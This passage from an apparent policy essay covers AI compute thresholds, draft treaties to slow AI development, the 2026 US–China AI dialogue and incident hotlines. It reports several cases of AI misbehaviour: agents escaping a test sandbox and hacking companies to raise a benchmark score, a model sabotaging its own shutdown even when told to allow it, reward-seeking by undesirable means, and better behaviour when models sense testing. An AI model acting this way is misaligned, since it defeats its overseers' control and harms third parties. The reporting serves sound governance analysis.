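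In December 2026 Anthropic gave evidence that this erosion was already well advanced. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan attributed this to rapid progress in training methods.

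Kaplan also claims that as AI research becomes more productive, a company might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one training run, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curves and reveals three generations of powerful internal models") from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Laws in California and New York use that number to define frontier models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵, which 3,200 H100s could reach in 90 days.

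With a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, Daley's rule would have given China no warning of most of these models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and guessed that one of the largest models, Claude Fable 5, had taken about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. If so, the rule would have applied to that model. But Nesov also thinks that methods developed since then could have made training about three times as efficient, so another model as good as Fable 5 might now need only about 10²⁶ operations.

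### Compute that the threshold does not count

A developer can also make a finished model more capable without training it again, by letting it work longer on a problem or by having it try many answers and keeping the best one. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, and a program can recognise a correct answer, at least one of 30 independent attempts will succeed 96 percent of the time. Access to a web search engine or programming tools can help too. For reasons like these, Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* calls training compute an increasingly unreliable guide to capability, but says it has advantages many other measures lack. One advantage, which Daley emphasises, is that the evidence is available before the model is complete.

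A model's ability also depends on how its developer divides compute between the stages of training. The first stage is pretraining, whose "loss" measures how badly the model predicts text. Reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, then rewards the model for good answers. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and about 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan attributes such gains to reinforcement learning.

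Kaplan was replying to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed that companies use pretraining loss to set common limits on AI development. Kaplan thinks such a limit could stop the wrong model. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than its o3 model, but o3 scored higher on the index, with 149 to GPT-4.5's 137. A company could also make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers do not pay for a good loss.

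A limit on pretraining might even make AI less safe, by pushing companies towards heavier reinforcement learning. Kaplan worries that a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores by undesirable means. As preliminary evidence, he compares four Claude models that went through later training together. The misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for the one with the smallest pretrained model to 2.67 for the one with the largest. But the largest also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better.

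Anthropic would combine pretraining loss with tests of finished models, measures of how well those models can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. It also plans to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its own risk assessors. These assessments measure the danger more directly than a count of operations does, but they require much more access. A company might grant that access to evaluators it helped choose. Between rival governments, replacing a count of operations with capability tests would correct one weakness of the rule but increase fears of spying.

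Another option is to monitor how a developer uses all its compute instead of looking for single large training runs. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it to run experiments, generate artificial training data and do reinforcement learning. Dean and Larsen's log would cover all of these uses. In their example, a company that slows down uses 20 percent of its compute to make AI more capable, down from 66 percent, and uses more to serve customers.

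Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not withstand serious attempts to cheat. They hope to keep the error to about 6 percent with extra safeguards. For a developer with the equivalent of a million H100 chips, a 6 percent error amounts to 60,000 chips, enough to finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in seven weeks. The log could reveal a large change in a company's priorities, but it could not rule out one secret model.

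Baker and colleagues do not expect any fixed limit on compute or capability to last indefinitely. They see verification as a way to understand the newest AI systems and prepare defences before similar systems spread. If governments needed more time, they could also restrict the production of AI chips and perhaps the large experiments that lead to better training methods. Limits on production would be comparatively easy to check because there are few chip factories and they are hard to hide. Limits on experiments would be much harder to check, because inspectors would have to judge the purpose of research that might use far fewer chips than a frontier training run.

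## Draft treaties to halt or slow AI development

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, published a draft treaty that would limit chip production, training runs and AI research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has fifteen articles and is the most detailed proposal of its kind. The treaty is meant to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people know how to build it safely, while letting them keep using existing AI.

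Scher and colleagues think that AI companies are not on course to learn in time how to give such a system reliable goals, and that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify a halt. They want the halt to cover every country. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, some other country would probably reach the frontier within a couple of years.

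### What the MIRI draft would ban

The draft sorts training runs by the number of operations they use. The middle column assumes the same chip speed as the earlier examples.

| Operations used in training | H100 chips needed to finish in 90 days | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Up to 3 | No restriction |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | 3 to 320 | Only with approval and under monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | More than 320 | Banned |

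Post-training has a lower cap of 10²³ operations. All these limits are low by current standards. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and they think setting the cap too high could be disastrous.

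A developer planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would give the treaty's technical body the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run, and the technical body could pause it if the results were alarming.

The draft treaty would require anyone with more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, worth about $500,000, to move them to a monitored facility. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares 16 chips to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Such a cluster could reach 10²² operations in 18 days but would need about five years to reach the cap. But 100 of these clusters, linked by fast enough connections, could reach the cap in 18 days. This is a good reason to restrict research on training one model across many sites, as the draft does.

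The research limits also cover more efficient chips, new ways of making them, and training methods that would greatly reduce the compute a powerful model needs. Without these limits the cap would soon lose its effect, because training becomes several times more efficient each year. The technical body would decide which research to supervise and which to forbid. Work on medical diagnosis and industrial automation, for example, could continue.

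Many of the provisions come from older treaties and laws:

| Provision | Precedent |
|---|---|
| No member may build superintelligence | Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Members gather their chips at monitored sites | START I, the 1991 US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons |
| Monitors watch chip factories | The INF Treaty's factory inspections and the IAEA's monitoring of reactors |
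| Members can request inspections at short notice | The Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Officials control sensitive research | The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which some nuclear information was secret from the moment of discovery |
| Members may use force as a last resort | Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter |

These precedents are not equally strong. The Soviet Union admitted inspectors to the gate of a missile factory, so it is easy to imagine monitors at a chip factory. The Atomic Energy Act is a much weaker precedent for a system in which a rival's officials help decide what a country's scientists may study, because the Act let a government control the work of its own scientists.

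### Who would enforce it

An executive council would run the agreement by unanimous consensus. The United States and China would be its first members and perhaps its only ones. A country accused of a violation would have five days to respond. If the council confirmed the violation, it could require closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions.

Because the council needs unanimity, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself, the problem Baruch wanted to solve in 1946 by ending the veto. The draft's solution, which is close to what Acheson and Lippmann said at the time, is to let any member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence act without waiting for the council. That member could start with trade restrictions or visa bans and, in an emergency or after exhausting the alternatives, attack the facility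 by cyber or military means. The attacker would have to explain its reasons publicly, limit harm to others and stop once the project stopped. The council would review whether the attack had been necessary and proportionate.

This amounts to MAIM with agreed rules. A training run above 10²⁴ operations is much easier to define than a bid for dominance. But gathering a country's chips at a few declared sites would make them easier to attack, so members would need to be confident that nobody would attack the sites on weak evidence.

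Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under such an agreement people would lose the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and some of its mechanisms could help authoritarian governments. They also say the political will for it does not exist. MIRI suggests a crisis or a surge of public support could change that quickly. It proposes starting with smaller steps, such as a joint promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on vital infrastructure, followed by advance notice of major training runs.

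### Pausing only dangerous models

A treaty could instead let development continue by default. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes that auditors examine every model above a compute threshold, along with its developer's security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable.

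Scholefield and colleagues found thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations in other proposals. Some proposals add a higher threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could build models. The exact number matters less in a conditional treaty, because crossing it leads to an examination rather than a ban.

More depends on the tests, which are not yet very good. The British institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Small changes in the wording of a question can noticeably alter the result, and nobody can anticipate every way a model might cause harm.

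Experts disagree about whether tests should have to show that a model is dangerous or that it is safe. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the researcher Luca Righetti wants tests that would convince policymakers a model is dangerous, such as a controlled trial of whether it helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to prove that a model is safe. Suppose tests clearly show that two of 20 models are dangerous and five are safe, and leave 13 in doubt. The institutes would pause two models under the first rule and 15 under the second.

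The conditional treaty would sacrifice far less than the MIRI draft if AI turned out to be safe. But it would require more intrusive checks, and a government might be unwilling to let a network that included a rival's institute examine its best models and stop its leading company.

### The pacing letter

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a slowdown yet. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the means to slow AI development if that became necessary.

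A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. The letter cited the broader risk that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it. It said competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone.

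Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. He also reproduces a count from the day of publication, when about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed. The number of signatories later passed 1,300. Such wide support is impressive, but endorsing the letter was easy for the companies because it didn't call for them to change anything.

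Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter understated the danger. In his view, some experts put the chance of AI destroying civilization at 2 to 20 percent and others put it above 90 percent, and engineers who disagreed like that about a bridge would close it at once. He also doubted that the "security measures" and "oversight" the letter mentions could contain a self-improving superintelligence. Mowshowitz largely shares his fears but defends the cautious wording, because it let people sign without agreeing on how large the danger was or when to act.

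In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged AI companies to coordinate the pace of development among themselves. They said such initiatives were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### How fast is AI research accelerating?

The strongest public evidence for the letter's concern came in November, when METR published its assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times.

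On the main public measure, an index of benchmark scores, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without that contribution.

Other evidence suggests a smaller change. The estimate falls to 1.4 when the index includes models from all developers, and Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration as of August. However, public tests miss the unreleased models that companies use internally. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement) reports that METR also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic removed the supporting analysis. The evidence for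 some acceleration at Anthropic is therefore good, but the exact rate is uncertain.

That uncertainty would be a problem for any agreement triggered by a particular rate of progress. In August Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

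Faster research leaves less time for diplomacy. The test-ban talks lasted five years, and if AI research moved twice as fast as before, companies would make ten years' worth of progress in that time. Faster research could also make accidents harder to catch. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that today's rare cases of misalignment "could compound as the models build their successors".

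### What the Institute for Progress recommends

The letter did not explain what pacing would involve. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examined the letter's claims and found real support for the view that companies are moving towards automated AI research. It thought the dangers were plausible but much harder to measure. IFP proposed an if-then rule, under which governments would identify the kinds of automated research that could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and compute to safety research, stronger defences or new uses for existing AI.

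A company could therefore slow its riskiest research without slowing its business. Progress might still be much faster than it is today, because the rule would aim only to prevent weekly or daily leaps in capability. A log like Dean and Larsen's could help governments check that the company had moved its compute.

IFP makes 23 recommendations to prepare for such a rule, most of which would be useful even if the danger proved small. One is to give CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, at least $84 million a year. Others are to build a data centre whose activity outsiders can fully verify and to use talks with China to develop joint guidelines.

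IFP also wants tighter export controls to extend the American lead and give the United States more time and leverage. The earlier examples of a careful monopolist suggest that more time would help. But the controls could undermine the joint guidelines, because China would have less reason to trust an agreement if the United States seemed to be using the preparations to get further ahead.

### Who decides when the limits end?

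Governments are unlikely to accept limits on AI without knowing how those limits could end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, navies, climate and the ozone layer. None included a test for deciding that the treaty had achieved its purpose and could end. Their exit terms mainly covered countries that wanted to leave early.

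Finke looks for a test that, in order of importance, tracks the real level of risk, leaves governments some freedom, gives a clear answer and has worked before. The aims of tracking risk and giving a clear answer conflict. A fixed expiry date is clear, but it may arrive while AI is still dangerous. Developers could also prepare for the date and race as soon as it passed, much as a state in the ten-year arms race gains by cheating in the final year.

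Another option is to keep a ban in place until experts agree that it can be lifted. Under the MIRI draft, the test would be an established consensus that methods of aligning superintelligence work. A 2025 statement with over 50,000 signatures, quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, called for both broad scientific consensus and "strong public buy-in" before a ban was lifted. Either test is more closely tied to the danger than a fixed date is, but companies with billions at stake would try to influence the experts, and a government might weigh unemployment or extinction differently from a council of scientists. Finke therefore considers giving the council narrower questions, such as whether researchers can prove that an AI system meets certain safety requirements.

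A halt could also make it harder to pass the test for ending it. Researchers might find an alignment method that works on weak models but be unable to check whether it works on stronger ones, because the treaty forbids building them. The MIRI draft reduces this problem by letting the technical body authorise special training runs for safety research. Finke envisages raising the compute limit in stages, which would also let researchers test their methods on slightly stronger models before anyone built much stronger ones.

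Finke recommends a fixed first period, with a new organisation created at its start to work out the conditions for relaxing the limits afterwards. This postpones the hardest decision until people know more, but the parties would have to sign without knowing what the organisation would decide. Finke would let them withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

The length of notice for withdrawal depends on whether members worry more about countries outside the agreement or about each other. Finke suggests four months, because that is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, and members might need to leave quickly if an outside country began catching up. The MIRI draft requires 12 months, during which the other members could make sure the departing country did not keep the capacity to build superintelligence. If the treaty covered nearly every country, as MIRI intends, the longer period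 would make more sense.

### The case against any agreement

Michaela Dodge, whose wider criticism of arms control appeared above, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies, reject all such agreements. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, make three main arguments:

- **China would cheat.** American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. Here Dodge and Hochberg rely on the German and Soviet examples from Dodge's wider critique.
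- **Only the leader would lose.** China is behind in AI models and chips, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down.
- **AI is not a countable weapon.** The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon, with nothing for an inspector to see. AI is an industrial capability that depends on chips, factories, electricity and skilled people.

(They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the part of the article that contains the third argument.)

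Instead, they want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny China chips, chipmaking tools, software and cloud services. They cite estimates that the United States and its allies could keep control of these essential supplies for five to ten years.

MIRI's draft, published eight months before this critique, already addresses all three arguments. Scher and colleagues assume that the parties will not trust each other, so the United States and China would each monitor compliance independently. They accept that the United States would lose its lead, but consider a race to superintelligence more dangerous. Under their draft, inspectors would count chips and training operations, so they would not have to judge whether a model was a weapon.

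The reply about counting is fairly strong. Dodge and Hochberg say inspections and ceilings cannot work for computing power, yet their plan relies on controlling the supply of chips. If a few factories make nearly all the advanced chips, inspectors can count new ones there. Counting the chips already in China would be harder, and the smuggling that Dodge and Hochberg describe would weaken both a treaty and their export controls.

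Cheating is a more serious problem for the MIRI draft. A training run at its cap needs only 320 H100 chips, a tiny fraction of the number smugglers have taken into China, so a determined government could probably hide a run somewhat above the cap. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need a hundred times as many chips and would be much harder to hide. The low cap therefore leaves a margin of safety, but more efficient training would shrink that margin. This makes the treaty depend heavily on the research limits that are hardest to check.

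Whether the United States should accept the loss of its lead depends on how dangerous the race is. In an example with invented numbers, the United States would lose 1,000 units in a catastrophe, 10 by giving up its lead, and 300 if China cheated secretly and became dominant. A treaty that cut the chance of catastrophe from 10 percent to 2 percent would reduce the expected loss by 80 units, or 70 after subtracting the loss of the lead. Signing would then be worthwhile if the chance of such cheating was below 23 percent. If the race carried only a 3 percent risk and the treaty cut it to 2 percent, the United States would gain nothing by signing, even if China never cheated.

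Dodge and Hochberg do not compare the risks in this way. They do take the danger of losing control seriously, citing tests in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven of 100 when researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. Yet denying chips to China would not make the fastest American models safer. Their argument is strongest against a treaty that relies on promises, but much weaker as a case for moving as fast as possible.

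### Restraint before a treaty

AI companies already make decisions that governments would once have made through arms control. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that a company's decision about whether and how to release an advanced model can directly affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction. For example, in April 2026 Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding software flaws, before the public had access.

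Shaw and colleagues think debate about AI has focused too much on human extinction and on terrorists who use a chatbot to build a bomb, and they point to dangers between these extremes. AI might help a technically advanced country overcome the last obstacles to building a nuclear weapon, or persuade leaders in a crisis that they have a brief chance to strike. In biology, someone could combine an AI model with a laboratory that runs experiments for remote customers, and inspectors might not know where to look until the work was well advanced.

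Shaw and colleagues propose "anticipatory arms control", which seeks restraint before a technology becomes a weapon or spreads too widely to limit. The proposed ban on mirror bacteria is one example. Companies, governments and weapons experts would agree on standards for AI before a company releases a system, because it may be unable to undo the release. Shaw and colleagues do not think existing treaties can adapt fast enough. At the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, negotiators removed every mention of AI from the draft text and still failed to agree on the text.

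In April 2026 more than 100 experts met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975. The organisers later published seven principles. Two of these are that people must keep meaningful control over any use of nuclear weapons and that AI developers must help to anticipate risks. Several leading AI companies and some governments have endorsed the continuing talks, and a second conference is due in April 2027.

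These principles are not binding, and Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that the process must also reach people who are not already convinced. A company that holds back a dangerous model protects the public only until a competitor releases a similar one. Governments can also intervene, but they do not always do it well. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as subject to export controls, and the company withdrew them from public release. Dodge and Hochberg complain that the order did not make clear whether it covered the models themselves, their use or both. They add that it supposedly followed a demonstration that users could bypass the models' safeguards, which they say is true of every leading language model. If standards were agreed in advance, companies could at least know what they had to prove.

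## The US–China talks on AI, 2023–2026

None of the draft treaties could work without the United States and China. So far the two governments have agreed to keep talking about AI, to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents and, at least by the American account, to keep people involved in major military decisions, but they have not agreed to limit what AI systems anyone builds.

### From Geneva to Washington

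In November 2023 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to begin official talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The Americans also complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on technology. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest.

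The clearest result came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and both affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Agreeing was easy, since neither leader would want a machine to start a nuclear war on his behalf. The statement did not cover the systems that inform the decision, so a president could decide freely and still be relying on a false report of an attack from an AI system.

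When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Zhu, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*, 2026). The countries' economic negotiators took up the task. On 20 September, while preparing for Xi's return visit, they discussed a communication channel for AI (eNCA, *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called this round the first AI dialogue under the trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Trade officials meet often, which should help keep AI on the agenda. But either side could also withhold cooperation on AI safety to win concessions on tariffs.

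Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI side by side. In both, the governments promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to create a channel for incidents. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), adds that the two armed forces want to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

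The two sides' texts use different names for the technology. The White House said they had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), but the Chinese list uses "AI". The difference could matter in practice because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, while most researchers use it for a machine far beyond human ability, which nobody has yet built. An official deciding whether something was an "SI incident" would need to know which meaning applied.

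### The November meeting and the Shenzhen understanding

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He made no commitment to slow AI development.

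It is unclear whether the dialogue then met as planned. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reported that when a journalist asked on 8 October, a foreign ministry spokesperson gave no date and suggested asking the department in charge. Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November would advance the dialogue, so officials may have treated the summit as the November exchange. But five days later, in a caption to Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next?"), the Chinese publication Caixin still described the next session as set for November. Neither government appears to have announced results from a separate meeting.

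The Shenzhen summit produced a new agreement, according to Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he added that SI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The second promise is narrower, since a drone that chose its own target in a border skirmish would break the first but perhaps not the second.

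The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. The article does not mention an agreement on military AI.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the dialogue** | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
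| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Incident channel** | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
| **Military AI, November** | Humans must take part in military decisions | AI in general must stay under human control |

The evidence for a military agreement is therefore mostly one American official's spoken summary. Xi's words are consistent with that summary, and China does not appear to have denied it. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

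### Two Cold War precedents

Some commentators have compared the incident channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", which was really a pair of teletype machines. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one letter from Khrushchev took almost 12 hours to reach Kennedy in readable form. Khrushchev eventually announced over Moscow radio that he would withdraw the missiles, because that was quicker. In June 1963 the American and Soviet governments agreed to connect their capitals directly. They chose text over speech to give translators time to work carefully and leaders time to think.

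The hotline's first serious use, in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, showed that it could prevent misunderstandings but not settle real conflicts of interest. After Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were heading there only to investigate. Soviet commanders nearby might otherwise have thought the aircraft were joining the war. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance, and Johnson moved American warships towards Syria.

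The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement was meant to prevent accidents between American and Soviet ships, which had been shadowing one another at close range. In 1967, an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of one another, signal their intentions and not aim their weapons at the other side's ships in mock attacks. It did not limit the size of either navy. Naval officers met every year to review complaints, and they kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had ended many other contacts.

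Dangerous encounters became less common, although the agreement could not stop a government that wanted one. In 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

Emergency lines between the United States and China have a worse record. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A China-US Focus analysis of the first AI talks questioned the value of an AI hotline because of such experiences.

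*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations, proposes that officials use the channel routinely for technical information, so that it is already working when an emergency comes. This resembles the naval officers' yearly meetings more than the hotline. Routine use would help with unfamiliarity and slow procedures, but not with a government that refuses to answer to show anger.

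### A cyber intrusion that nobody has claimed

Unlike a ship flying a flag, an AI agent may leave no reliable sign of who sent it. Suppose an agent breaks into the computers that control a Chinese city's electricity and cuts the power. Its commands come through rented servers in Singapore, and it seems to be running on an American company's model. American intelligence might have sent it, criminals might have stolen the model, or the agent might have escaped from a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

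Chinese officials use the new channel to ask what is happening. The American on duty may not know, because the company may not have noticed that an agent is missing, and an intelligence agency would be reluctant to tell a duty officer about a secret operation. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, nine American agencies and offices have something to contribute on frontier AI, but none is clearly in charge of testing models or reducing risks with China. The Chinese government has a similar problem. Public statements had not settled who would staff the channel by mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

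The American reply also has to be believable. Suppose Chinese officials initially think there is a 30 percent chance that the American government is responsible. The table uses invented figures to compare three possible responses.

| American response | Chance of this response if innocent | Chance of this response if responsible | Chinese belief in American responsibility afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
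| **A simple denial** | 95% | 90% | 29% |
| **Technical details that help China stop the agent** | 60% | 5% | 3% |
| **No such details** | 40% | 95% | 50% |

A denial changes almost nothing, because a guilty government would also deny responsibility. Technical details are much more persuasive, because a government attacking the power supply would be unlikely to help restore it. They are also useful in practice, since the company could tell Chinese engineers how to recognise its agent's traffic. The company could also cut off the account the agent uses to reach the model.

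But an innocent government might hold back the details to protect a company's secrets or because it has not found them yet. In the example, silence would raise Chinese suspicion from 30 to 50 percent. If innocent governments shared the details 95 percent of the time, silence would raise it to 89 percent. A channel that works well therefore makes silence more alarming. Governments could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance to reply quickly with only what they know, then send the details within a day or two.

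The proposed recommendations would limit the channel to shared dangers such as accidents, theft and misuse by criminals, with openly hostile acts by governments handled elsewhere. That limit is reasonable once everybody knows what happened, but officials should be able to use the channel until then, because nobody would know in the first hours of this case. Researchers at Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, warn that an AI-enabled cyber incident could easily look like deliberate escalation. The channel might be most valuable as a way for officials to persuade each other to wait for better evidence.

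If the attack is real, waiting also gives the attacker time to do more damage. China would be wise to disconnect the affected computers while it waited. This would protect the city without harming anyone in the United States.

### Why behaviour is easier to limit than capability

The 1972 naval rules succeeded partly because the captains they protected could see a violation at once, such as another ship cutting across their bow. Neither navy had to scrap a ship or reveal a design, and either could return to its old habits if the other cheated, so there was little to gain from cheating. A limit on AI capability would require much more of governments, and one that secretly built a better model might keep the advantage long after its rival found out.

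The Shenzhen understanding has only some of these strengths. Neither side has to give up a weapon, which makes it easier to accept. But a missile looks the same whether an officer or a computer launched it, so neither side could tell whether the other had broken the promise. Compliance would depend mainly on each government's wish to control its own forces. That wish is strong for nuclear weapons but weaker for air defences, which may have only seconds to react.

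It is also unclear what being "involved" requires. A general could approve an operation in the morning and let software choose the targets for the rest of the day. Danzig argued that even someone who approved each target might be a poor check on the computer. A more useful rule would specify which decisions a person must make, such as starting an attack on another country's territory, and what the person must know before making them.

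The incident channel needs definitions too. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what a notification would contain. People close to the Chinese negotiators said that time had been short in September and that they hoped to settle details in November, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US and China discuss in November's AI dialogue?"), a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The commentary proposes that the governments first agree on what counts as a major risk or a severe loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if a government fails to report one.

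The provisional American-Chinese channel described above would instead be voluntary, so a government may report only the incidents that its rival would soon discover anyway. Under a compulsory system, the rival cannot punish a failure to report until it learns of the incident, and the threat of punishment may discourage a government from disclosing one it initially failed to report.

A sensible compromise would be to make reporting compulsory for a short list of incidents, such as the theft of a leading model's weights or the spread of an AI agent beyond its developer's control. Reporting of other incidents could remain voluntary. Each government would then have a reason to require reports from its own companies, because it could not keep its promise without them.

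Some experts want the dialogue to go further. The Center for American Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, urged officials to seriously discuss the risk of people losing control of frontier models. It argued that faster AI development and recent incidents with rogue AI made this urgent, and it saw signs that both sides might be open to it. Abiri thinks the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. That would build on Bessent's plan to compare testing methods, and it could prevent accidents that the channel would only report. It would also bring the talks closer to the development limits in the draft treaties, which neither government has said it wants.

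### Chips, copying and the wish to win

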